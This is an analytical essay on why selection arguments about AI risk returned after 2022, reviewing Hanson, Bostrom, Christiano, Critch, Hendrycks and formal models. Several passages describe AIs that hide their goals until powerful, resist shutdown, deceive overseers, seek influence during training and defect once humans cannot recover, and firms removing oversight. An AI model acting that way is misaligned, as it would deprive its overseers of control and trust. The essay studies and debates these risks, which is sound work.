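# Why population-level selection arguments regained standing in AI risk thought after 2022

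## What a selection argument claims and how to test why it returned

A selection argument about artificial intelligence predicts what future AI systems will be like by looking at which systems people and firms copy, keep and fund, rather than at any single system's goals. If a flattering chatbot attracts more users than a blunt one, and companies build their next chatbots on it, flattery spreads whether or not anyone intended it. In a version that many later papers cite, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition among companies and militaries would favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power.

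Writers on AI risk had largely set selection arguments aside and given most of their attention to the danger of a very capable agent pursuing goals that people do not share. As late as July 2024, *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, an overview by the research group AI Impacts, described malign agents as apparently the most discussed extinction scenario and gave destructive competition a short entry of its own. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry still thought in 2026 that debates on AI safety underrated the possibility of AI systems evolving. By then, though, other researchers were applying the equations of population biology to AI, and some were running experiments. Selection arguments may have regained readers after 2022 because the world changed in ways that made them more plausible, because researchers changed what they chose to study, or both.

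### Three conditions

Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's account of evolution by natural selection to three principles: individuals in a population differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). These principles do not require genes. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and wrote that a population would evolve just as well through cultural transmission. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of nutrient broth undergo selection if one divides faster. A selection argument about AI therefore does not depend on competition for a fixed pool of customers or chips, because unequal rates of copying are enough.

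Variation among AI systems is easy to find. Developers' models differ in their trained parameters, and the same model behaves differently under different system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives it before a user types anything. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built populations of twenty agents that all ran on one model and differed only in their system prompts.

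AI models can inherit traits from earlier models to different degrees. An exact copy of a model's parameters preserves everything. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data and preserves much of it. Distillation trains a new model on an older one's outputs, which passes on behaviour but not parameters. Hendrycks counts even training from scratch as heredity, because developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. How much resemblance survives training from scratch is an open question, and it could shrink. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) expects that advanced AIs may design successors that have little in common with them after one generation.

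For AI, differential reproduction mostly means unequal deployment and funding, and no system has to copy itself. A popular AI system runs in more copies than an unpopular one, and its revenue helps pay for a successor. In Harris's model, an AI's fitness is the amount of computing that humans allot to its descendants.

The units of selection can be prompts, models, product lines or whole firms, because the principles hold for anything that varies, reproduces and inherits. Arguments this general can gain acceptance with little evidence. Lewontin observed that biologists had produced plenty of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism but almost no direct verification, and he found it remarkable that the idea was so widely accepted anyway. Pilgrim and colleagues make a similar complaint about selection arguments in AI, which they find are "largely made in the abstract".

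### The arithmetic of two types

Suppose a population contains two types of system, A and B. Let p be A's share, and let w_A and w_B be the factors by which each type multiplies in one round, which might be a product cycle or a generation of models. The average growth factor is w̄ = p·w_A + (1 − p)·w_B, and A's share after the round is

p' = p · w_A / w̄

Harris uses the same rule for any number of types. If A starts with 1% of the population and a 5% advantage, so that w_A = 1.05 and w_B = 1, its share after one round is 1.0495%, a change that nobody would notice. But the ratio of A to B grows by 5% every round. It starts at 1 to 99, so it has to grow ninety-ninefold for A to reach half of the population, which takes about 95 rounds (1.05^95 ≈ 103). After 47 rounds A still has only 9%, so the absence of a visible shift does not rule out selection.

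Selection takes even longer when the favored type starts out rare. With the same advantage, a type that starts at one in a million needs about 284 rounds to exceed half the population. Lo and Zhao (2026) prove in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that, in their model, adaptation by selection alone can take arbitrarily long when the best-adapted individuals are rare at the start.

A type's advantage depends on its surroundings. Lewontin describes a test-tube experiment by Sol Spiegelman's group on self-copying RNA molecules. With an inhibitor in the mixture, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1, so a mutant with a 1% share would pass 50% in roughly 26 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every minute, so their shares would have stayed the same. Likewise, an AI product may gain share under one pricing rule or with one kind of customer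 but not with another.

Without heredity, A's share cannot grow. If each new system has a 1% chance of being A whatever its parent was, the share stays at 1% however large A's advantage. With partial heredity, the result depends on how faithfully types are copied. If each new system copies its parent's type 90% of the time and otherwise draws at random as before, A's 5% advantage raises its share to just under 2%, where it stays. If copying succeeds 99% of the time, A settles at about 79%. It is therefore easier to establish whether AI systems have heredity at all than whether traits pass on faithfully enough for the advantage to build up.

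The Price equation, which Harris derives on the way to his own model, covers the general case. For any trait z, with an average z̄ across the population,

change in z̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + average change in z from parent to offspring

where parents count in proportion to how much they reproduce. The covariance is the effect of selection: z rises if systems with more of it multiply faster. The remaining term is the effect of transmission, and deliberate engineering enters there. A developer who trains a bad habit out of each new model can cancel everything that selection added. All three conditions then hold and the population does not change, which is awkward for the usual statement that the three together suffice. Philosophers of biology know the statement to be loose. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, held that the standard three-part summaries admit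 counterexamples and offered two new formulations. For AI the three conditions remain a serviceable checklist, so long as one adds that selection must outrun whatever people do to correct it.

Neither equation determines whether the trait that spreads is a bad one. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that evolution through selection does not by itself make AIs selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Müller and colleagues also distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans control the copying, from ecosystem scenarios, in which they do not. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone. In addition to the three conditions, an argument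 from selection to danger must therefore assume that selection is stronger than deliberate control and that the traits that win harm people.

### Training, power-seeking and the singleton

Something like selection also happens within the training of a single model, and it is easily confused with selection among systems. Training strengthens whatever patterns of computation earn reward, so patterns compete within one network. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines which motives could prevail. A reward-seeker aims for a high score on the current task, an influence-seeker aims to keep shaping what the deployed model does, and a schemer seeks that influence as a means to some further end. These are hypotheses about a single model's motives. Selection among systems acts on whole models, prompts or firms, and requires no such motives. To exclude strategy,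 Pilgrim and colleagues gave their agents no memory, no feedback and no knowledge of the payment rule.

Selection during training can interact with competition between firms. Redwood Research imagines a developer whose training keeps producing visibly misaligned models, and who must deploy one anyway, train harder against the warning signs, or lose the race to a competitor. Competition then partly determines which model reaches the public. The distinction between the two processes is even less clear for systems that revise themselves. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) applies the concepts of variation, selection and inheritance to such systems, in which a local failure can persist through later versions.

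Selection arguments also differ from the better-known idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any intelligent agent will seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the standard statement of this idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that agents will pursue it for that reason alone, since they have more than one goal. Money is useful for nearly everything, but most people who need more of it do not rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. A forecast of catastrophe also requires agents to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that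 neither the informal arguments nor the leading theorems show that they would.

None of this counts against a selection argument. An AI system with no interest in power can still come to run a large part of an economy if firms that use it outgrow firms that do not. The argument's weak points are its assumptions about how accurately traits are copied, how strongly humans correct them, and how harmful the traits that spread are.

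The two arguments also apply to rather different futures. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the convergence claim but doubts that it predicts much without knowledge of an agent's final goals. Tarsney concludes that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Selection has time to work in nearly the opposite situation, where many systems coexist and none can eliminate the rest.

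The extreme case is called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. An obvious route to it is a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman so quickly that one project leaves all others behind. The glossary entry *Singleton* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, lists an AI that has undergone an "intelligence explosion" as one candidate.

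Selection has little effect under a singleton, which can stop rivals from catching up and so end the competition. If it allows variety under its control, it can decide which variants multiply. Bostrom counted this power to reshape the fitness function among a singleton's advantages. Anyone who expected a fast takeoff to produce a singleton could reasonably treat selection among AIs as a brief early phase.

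### Candidate causes and three tests

Five developments might explain why the prelude came to look longer and more important. Several laboratories now work at the frontier, so capable systems come from more than one designer. Companies deploy their models to mass audiences, and users' preferences can affect which behaviours carry over into the next version. Businesses use AI across the economy, which may extend selection from the software to the firms that buy it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so copying continues beyond the developer's control. Finally, doubts have grown about a sudden takeoff, and a gradual one would make a singleton less likely and leave more time for competition. Unlike the other four developments, this is a change in opinion rather than in the world, and it may or may not be justified.

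The rival explanation is that the argument returned more because of changes in the field than because of the facts. A growing community with new money and new organisations will look for topics, and a neglected argument is a good candidate. The intended audience also matters. Hendrycks noted that his paper, unlike most of his writing, was for a wide audience. Within months, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), with Hendrycks as first author, repeated the case in a section that explicitly draws heavily on the earlier paper. The two papers are therefore not independent signs of renewed interest, since both reflect one author's decision.

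Three tests help to sort the possible causes. The first is timing. A proposed cause should have changed months before the writings appeared, because papers take that long to write. A cause that fails this test can be ruled out, but passing proves little because a great deal about AI changed in the same few years.

The next test is whether the writings' arguments depend on the proposed cause, not just whether an introduction mentions it. We can check by removing the cause and seeing whether a step of the argument fails. For example, Hendrycks's argument that AIs will vary relies on the expectation that useful AIs will multiply gradually, rather than one system leaping ahead overnight. Without that expectation the step fails, so doubt about a sudden takeoff passes the test, at least for his paper.

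The last test is bearing, or whether the fact makes some premise of the argument more probable. Evidence E supports a premise H when P(E | H) is greater than P(E | not H), and the support is stronger the further the ratio of the two lies above 1. Widespread business use of AI, taken alone, is very weak evidence for selection among firms, because one would expect it whether adopters outgrow their competitors or merely keep pace with them. Figures showing that adopters grew faster would be stronger evidence, provided that the faster growers were not simply the firms with money to spend on AI. Bearing also has to be judged separately for each premise, since evidence that a model's traits persist through fine-tuning supports heredity but has no bearing on harm.

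Evidence can support selection arguments without having caused their return, and events can cause the return without supporting the arguments. The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues demonstrated that agents evolve under simple market rules, which bears directly on whether the conditions can be met. But it dates from October 2026, so it cannot have led anyone to take up selection arguments in 2023. A frightening news story or a mistaken belief could prompt researchers to revive the arguments without supporting any of the premises.

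The selection argument may have good evidence behind it and still have returned for other reasons. A change in the community's focus becomes the better explanation if the relevant facts had been in place for years before 2022 while few people drew the conclusion, or if papers on selection have increased only as fast as papers on AI risk in general.

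## Scenarios with many AIs before 2022, and when the revival began

Writers had been publishing selection arguments since at least 1994, and the term "revival" implies that these arguments had faded before 2022. Most of the early ones were about uploads, computer models of particular human brains that would behave as the originals did.

### Uploads and star colonists

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who agrees to a new copy whenever that copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Copies need no upbringing or law school, so their number grows until the wage for contract law falls to the lowest that any such lawyer will accept. By then a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of one person. This process also selects for values, because the uploads that multiply are capable people who will work for little and who prize life even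 when it is hard. Lenders speed up the selection by seeking out such people. Heredity is close to perfect, since a copy starts with all of its original's values. Hanson expected the winners to be lineages with the best long-term return on all their investments, including copies, because lineages that copied themselves for the sake of it would run down their wealth. Hanson was fairly cheerful about this, expected total wealth to rise, and preferred accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, to holding them back.

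Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied similar reasoning to colonists spreading between the stars. If a colony launches N seed ships and must launch A for one to survive the journey, then at the frontier, where every star system is still free, it leaves N/A successors. If that ratio stayed above 1, some lineage could trade a little growth for a little more speed, pull ahead, and become the new frontier. The frontier is therefore stable only when N/A equals 1 and everyone there travels as fast as a lineage can without dying out. This result doesn't depend on what the first colonists wanted, but Hanson explicitly assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that nobody enforces property rights over empty star systems. Hanson (2008) made the point more generally and without equations, arguing that whether our descendants plunder or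 conserve depends on how strongly they coordinate.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, drew a darker conclusion from much the same premises. The essay had been half-written since 2001, according to a mailing-list message from Bostrom that Wilson (2004) quoted. In the first of its two scenarios, uploads compete by buying in skills. They rent arithmetic, then language, and finally hire executive modules to run their personal lives, while uploads that still do things for themselves lose out. The outcome could be a rich and intricate economy with no conscious beings in it. In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious, but competition rewards constant drudgery, and humour, love and play disappear. Bostrom did not predict either outcome and wanted only to undermine the confidence that evolution leads somewhere good.

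Bostrom argued that preventing the harmful types from arising would fail, because some people alive now would happily copy themselves and give up leisure. The remaining option was to change which types are fit, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their human range. But a country that did this alone would lose ground to countries that did not, and selection would start again among countries. Bostrom concluded that evolution could be controlled only by a singleton, a single supreme power of the kind that stories of a fast takeoff treat as the danger.

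Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) applied the argument to AI instead of uploads. It suggested that systems with no respect for human life and property might beat those that wanted to protect humanity, much as stripped-down RNA molecules won in Spiegelman's test tubes. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) expanded the 1994 essay into a full description of an upload society. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander responded in *Book Review* (2016), and the economist Bryan Caplan responded at Econlib (2016). Caplan argued that the selection step undermined the rest of the book. If employers copy only a tiny hand-picked sample of people, they will presumably pick humble workaholics with hardly any private life, so we can learn little about uploads from the habits of ordinary humans.

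### Patterns that expand their own influence

In March 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to machine learning in *What failure looks like* (Christiano 2019). He wanted to replace the stock image of a single malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise.

Part I is about measurement. Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, and badly for goals that can't, such as helping Bob work out whether he should. Machine learning widens that gap. Companies, police forces and legislatures get better at hitting their measured targets, while the targets drift away from what people wanted. For example, a police force reduces complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice and fix the measures, but eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning and need their own trial and error. Selection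 plays only a minor part, in that states that try to slow these changes fall behind economically and militarily.

Part II depends on selection throughout, and runs roughly as follows.

1. Some patterns tend to expand their own influence. Christiano's examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once present, they can come to dominate a large system unless competitors or deliberate efforts hold them back.
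2. Machine learning tries out enormous numbers of policies (ways of behaving) and refines those that score well in training.
3. When policies understand the world well enough, an influence-seeking one will also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence.
4. Influence-seekers are then hard to remove. If developers give more power to systems that seem nice, they reward seeming nice. Automated monitoring is open to the same pressure as the systems it monitors.
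5. Influence-seekers behave usefully until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Then a war or a cyberattack starts a cascade, and it no longer pays them to play along.

Christiano did not know how often step 3 would produce influence-seekers. One reason to expect a lot of them is that many different goals lead to seeking influence, while the intended goal is very specific. But training changes successful policies gradually, and a policy might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence.

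All three of Lewontin's conditions are met, because policies differ, the better scorers survive, and each new policy is a modified version of a successful one. But most of this happens while a model is being trained, not among deployed systems or firms. Christiano deliberately treated the two cases together, and meant the concern to apply whether the reasoning happens in one computer or across an economy, and whether the trial and error is done by an algorithm or by engineers tinkering with an automated company. A commenter gave the plainest reading of the concern as a selection argument while correcting a Vox article that had taken "influence" to mean charm and persuasion. The commenter wrote that systems that try to grow in power and number tend to do so, and selection therefore favours them if people produce them and fail to weed them out.

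The story still relies only partly on selection. Selection explains why influence-seekers become common, but the catastrophe in step 5 also requires systems that plan and wait, which a pure selection argument does not need. The story also depends on how fast AI progresses. Christiano noted that broad deployment is less likely the faster progress is, and that with a fast enough takeoff the same problems would play out within one laboratory. The post adds in brackets that none of its concerns are novel.

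### The production web

Two years later, in March 2021, Andrew Critch went further by describing scenarios without scheming. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause.

In the main story, competing technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated firms negotiate faster and start trading mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that can soon mine, build and manufacture without buying anything from outside. One firm in the web writes software that also does engineering, including upgrades to the management software, and within a few years most of the firms employ no humans. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a legal case, since competition law focuses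 on harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the firms' facilities are too well defended and too necessary to switch off, and arable land, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

Critch then retold the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the strict ones relax or lose importance. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whoever carries out the steps. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant, where different people lead at different moments and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins. In Critch's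 stories, the process is competitive pressure to produce, and aligning or shutting down one firm's AI would not stop it.

In the last and fastest version, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency are covering the Earth in factories by the second year. So Critch's argument needs several competitors but, unlike much writing about many AIs, does not need a slow takeoff. Critch thought self-replicating factories were more likely with several competitors because of "competitive pressures selecting for agents" that produce more quickly.

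That phrase makes the production web a loose selection argument about firms. Automation spreads by purchase and imitation, and the post gives no figure for how much faster an automated firm would grow. A forum reviewer called it one of the most important posts ever written on the subject but considered this its weak point, since big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. Another reader thought the post was a distraction because, in their view, the biggest problems do concern agents and their goals.

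Christiano objected in the comments, asking why a company would aim at "maximizing production" if its AI were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate, join the same trading network and produce just as efficiently, then hand the proceeds to its owners. He asked at what point it would start using its resources against them. If food and oxygen were running short, an aligned AI would work to secure both. Christiano suspected that the story rested on an unstated assumption that the AI was misaligned in the ordinary way.

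Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. In his example, the automated chief executive at first checks in regularly with the board. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the system to proceed without them, even after a warning that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano considered this a textbook case of misalignment, since the system keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want, and he thought better alignment research would fix it.

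They also disagreed about the strength of selection. Critch held that entities that aim only to acquire resources tend to beat those that also care about, say, their children. Christiano answered that they win very slowly. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, your share of the economy falls by about half by the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold. The loss seems to be even smaller than that. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, your share falls to 10,000^(−0.04/0.99), or about 69% of what it was. Critch replied that the large advantage comes early, when a culture that cares about human values finds that the easiest way to gain influence is to copy its rivals' more ruthless processes. Christiano asked why those processes were better at gaining influence in the first place, and did not get an answer that settled the question.

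Christiano seems to have had the stronger argument on this point in 2021. If caring about people is only a small competitive disadvantage, selection against it is weak, so the production web requires either a large disadvantage or AI that was poorly aligned to begin with. Critch's example of boards does show how the disadvantage could become large if human oversight is what slows a firm down, but neither of them had data on whether it does. In the same thread, Critch put at least 10% on human extinction this century through a race to the bottom between cultures, and at most about 3% on a takeover by a single power.

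### What researchers thought in August 2020

A survey taken between the two posts shows how far opinion had already moved. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 answered. They asked the researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or some other, had been the cause.

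| Scenario offered | Does it contain selection? |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence": one hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | No |
| Part II of Christiano's post: several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically | Yes, mainly in training |
| Part I of Christiano's post: AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure | Only at the edges |
| A war between humans that AI makes worse | No |
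| Deliberate misuse of AI | No |

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Respondents disagreed sharply despite the similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of them. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds on a fair die).

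The survey can't show how many researchers believed in selection, because its one-sentence summary of Part II mentions accidental training but leaves out the comparison with economies and ecosystems. The production web was not yet an option, so anyone who had something like it in mind would have had to answer "other". Scott Alexander did include selection when he described the results in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, presenting Part II as a story about techniques that "evolve" and "select" AIs.

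The results are more informative about the scenario that selection arguments had to compete with, a single hostile superintelligence. By 2020 it was one worry among several, and 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for it since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned that these respondents might still believe in a fast takeoff but have come to think other disasters were more likely to happen first. The 69% figure also relies on people's memory of their old opinions. Still, Clarke and colleagues wrote in 2021 that almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

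### Three ways to date the revival

One could argue that population-level selection arguments never lost their standing. The works by Hanson, Bostrom, Sotala, Christiano and Critch appeared with gaps of no more than six years between them, and others could be added to the list. Critch named Alexander's "ascended economy" (2016), a network of companies that run without humans, as a forerunner of the production web, and with some hesitation added Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay about systems that everyone hates but nobody can leave.

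Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is good evidence of this continuity. The PhilPapers index added the paper on 13 June 2023, so by date it belongs to the revival. It defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as it did when farming peoples displaced hunter-gatherers despite being worse fed and sicker. Assadi generalises Bostrom's argument about the singleton. A world government could prevent such a future, but so could strong coordination among many powers, or a lasting advantage of defence over attack that lets a community ignore its competitors. If nothing else can prevent it, its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing.

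Assadi draws on older sources. He takes the scenarios of digital minds and space colonisation from Bostrom and Hanson, thanks Hanson for comments, and says that Part II of Christiano's post "arguably" belongs with them. The recommended reading for Assadi's interview on the podcast Hear This Idea included *The Age of Em*, Alexander's Moloch essay and Bostrom on singletons. Assadi does not cite Hendrycks's paper from the same year, and the main examples don't involve chatbots or open-weight models. The standard counterargument, that people with humane values could compete hard now and enjoy the proceeds later, is also old. Assadi traces it to Carl Shulman in 2012, and Christiano used a version of it against Critch.

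A few authors kept making selection arguments, but most of the field paid them little attention. Assadi calls the works that treat evolutionary futures at length "relatively few" and lists them in a footnote. Hanson and Bostrom wrote about half of them. Clarke and colleagues likewise found that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than any other.

The case for dating the revival to 2019 is that Christiano's post put a selection mechanism into a scenario that the whole field then discussed. Within eighteen months, the post had supplied two of the five options in a survey of leading researchers. Critch's post followed, and dozens of forum posts linked to it before the end of 2022, including two with evolution or natural selection in their titles. The case against 2019 is that neither Christiano nor Critch presented the argument as one about natural selection. Critch's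 list of predecessors includes neither Bostrom's essay nor anything by Hanson, which suggests that a second line of thought, from economics and the study of institutions, reached similar conclusions separately.

Hendrycks made a narrower contribution in 2023 by arguing explicitly from the three conditions, applying them to AI systems instead of uploads, and addressing a wide public. The revival began then if it means that kind of argument, but between 2019 and 2021 if it means taking seriously a world of many competing AIs in which no single villain is to blame. Later writing on gradual disempowerment continues the latter revival, which is still incomplete. The forum post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* complains that most scenarios in which very capable AI arrives within a few years still end with one project or one system in control.

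The earlier date is better for most purposes, and it narrows the list of possible causes. Chatbots reached a mass public only at the end of 2022, too late to have prompted Christiano's and Critch's writing or the survey answers. Doubts about a sudden takeoff were already in print by then, and Christiano's post relies on them.

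## Hendrycks's 2023 paper and competition among AI laboratories

The main evidence that the revival began after 2022 is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, released in March 2023. Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. He concludes that the most influential future AI agents will tend to be selfish.

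Hendrycks calls an AI "selfish" if its behaviour spreads its own information, such as its code or its habits, at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. His examples include an AI that hides its real goals until it is powerful, a chatbot so charming that people are outraged at the idea of destroying it, and an AI that automates a task and leaves people without work. This definition is so wide that almost any product that replaces labour qualifies, which makes it easy to show that selection favours selfish systems. It is much harder to show that this leads to catastrophe, because that argument also needs evidence that markets reward deception, which evidence that they reward automation does not provide.

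### From three conditions to selfish machines

Hendrycks adopts Lewontin's conditions, which he calls variation, retention and differential fitness. He expects variation because several AIs can work in parallel, because armies, companies and private users will adapt them to different purposes, and because a mixed group of models makes fewer errors than any single one, much as a jury can outperform one expert. These are good reasons to expect variation, but not necessarily in the traits that matter for safety. Models from a few similar training processes could differ in tone and skill and still share the same faults.

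Retention can come from copying a model, modifying it or imitating its behaviour, and Hendrycks counts any resemblance between versions as retention. That is enough for selection to operate, but how much change it produces depends on how faithful the copying is.

Under differential fitness, the paper lists traits that could help an AI spread, including being useful, merely seeming useful, and being hard to switch off. A company is more likely to shut down an AI that is simple to deactivate than one integrated into its daily operations.

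Competition determines how strongly such traits spread. In the paper's main story, companies at first check their AIs' work carefully. After months without having to correct anything, they drop the checks to save money, then give the systems vaguer goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Less scrupulous companies replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", which gives their agents more options, so those agents tend to win.

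In the military version of the argument, a government is certain it will lose a war unless it gives its AI weapons more autonomy, and it estimates a 10% chance of losing control of them if it does. If the extra autonomy would prevent defeat, the government will accept the risk unless it thinks losing control is more than ten times as bad as losing the war.

Most of this is prediction, and it helps to separate it from the evidence that the paper cites.

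| Step | Cited as observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Companies already use different models for different tasks | Armies, firms and individuals will each give agents their own goals and limits |
| Retention | Developers reuse architectures and datasets that worked | AIs will design and train their successors |
| Differential fitness | Users left Internet Explorer for better browsers, and competitors imitated TikTok's short clips | Agents that resist shutdown or only seem useful will spread |
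| Erosion of safety | Deep learning displaced rule-based programs that people could inspect | Firms will loosen constraints and remove oversight |
| Selfishness | Cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young, and Meta's game-playing AI Cicero betrayed human allies at Diplomacy | AIs will deceive their overseers and gain power |

The history of the field is the nearest thing to an observed case of safety losing. People could read the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but not those of AlphaZero, which taught itself the game, and language models are more opaque still. Developers gave up this transparency because deep learning could do things that hand-written rules could not. A single laboratory without competitors would probably have made the same switch, so the history does not establish that rivalry caused it.

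Hendrycks argues that the conditions for selection are bound to hold and that only its intensity is in doubt, which he presents as a strength of the argument. His conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the intensity of selection, which the paper does not estimate.

### Kindness and remedies

Natural selection has also produced vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours and worker ants that never breed, but Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind such kindness would mostly exclude humans if AIs evolved. Animals and people return favours when they expect something back, but a far more capable AI would gain little from humans. Groups of cooperators can beat groups of cheats, but groups made up entirely of AIs would beat groups that also include humans. He also cautions against relying on clever AIs to discover morality, since this would protect humans only if reason can discover moral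 truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them.

Under kin selection, helping a relative spreads when r·b > c, where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper and r is how closely the two are related. Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round in the paper, although he has it roughly right in his lecture slides. He puts r between humans and AIs close to zero and remarks that we are more closely related to cows. On the paper's own terms, that is less obvious than it looks. If shared information counts as well as shared genes, models trained on an enormous amount of human writing have a good deal in common with us.

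To shape an AI's goals, Hendrycks suggests a simulated "moral parliament" in which ethical theories hold seats in proportion to how likely people think they are to be true. He also suggests an artificial conscience, which is a separate module that blocks harmful actions, and automated inspection of a model's inner workings. For populations of AIs, he proposes a "Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and humans that would act against any AI trying to dominate. Bostrom had thought that only a singleton could control evolution, whereas the Leviathan would keep many powers in place and have them police one another. Hendrycks concedes that the Leviathan would fail if one AI were stronger than all the rest combined, or if its members colluded against people.

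"Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" ends with three recommendations: support safety research, give AIs no rights for the next several decades, and have companies and countries cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. By the paper's reasoning, cooperation matters most because competition would weaken the other safeguards.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen responded in April 2023 with *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He could not see why Hendrycks found the paper so convincing. Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, but the argument was entirely verbal, even though evolutionary biology and economics both have many formal models. Cowen wanted any formal model of the argument to include two simple ideas.

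Cowen argued that humans do the selecting, at least in the early days. People were already choosing GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 because they preferred it, so for a while AIs would evolve to please us. He doubted that most of us want ruthless assistants, any more than we want ruthless employees. He also argued that people can write contracts that reward an AI for results. An AI that does not mind risk could bear all the gains and losses of its work, which would give it every reason to do the work well. People would select against AIs that did no work at all by no longer investing in them.

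Hendrycks's paper partly anticipates the first idea. It lists seeming useful as a trait that spreads, and an appendix argues that the distinction between human choice and natural selection matters little when competition dictates what humans choose. But Cowen was right that the paper has no detailed account of what buyers want. Philosophers have since raised a related objection in *The Selfish Machine*, which accepts that markets select among AIs but doubts that this makes the AIs selfish. Contracts work only if the hirer can measure the results.

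On the podcast EconTalk, Cowen made the same demand for a mathematical model to AI risk writers in general. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* is a prediction market on whether Cowen would acknowledge such a model by 15 October 2023. That same month, in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen wrote that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". More models followed in 2026, including Harris's.

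The 2023 model came from two economists, Ely and Szentes. The January 2024 version of their paper, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. The software in each machine has a setting h. The machine puts the first h units of its output into new machines and the rest into goods for people. In the efficient economy h equals 1, so each machine builds exactly one replacement. If a small error produces some machines with h = 1 + ε, they multiply slightly faster than the rest.

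If buyers can read the software perfectly, the price of the self-promoting machines falls, firms use fewer of them, and they die out. But buyers may see only a noisy signal of how much each machine produces. A smaller fault then gives a smaller advantage in multiplying, but it is also harder to spot, and the market penalty shrinks faster than the advantage. To simplify, let the advantage be ε and the penalty kε², where k measures how well buyers can monitor. At ε = 0.01 the penalty outweighs the advantage only if k is above 100, and at ε = 0.001 only if k is above 1,000. For any given k, a small enough fault still spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that, when the signal is noisy, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing.

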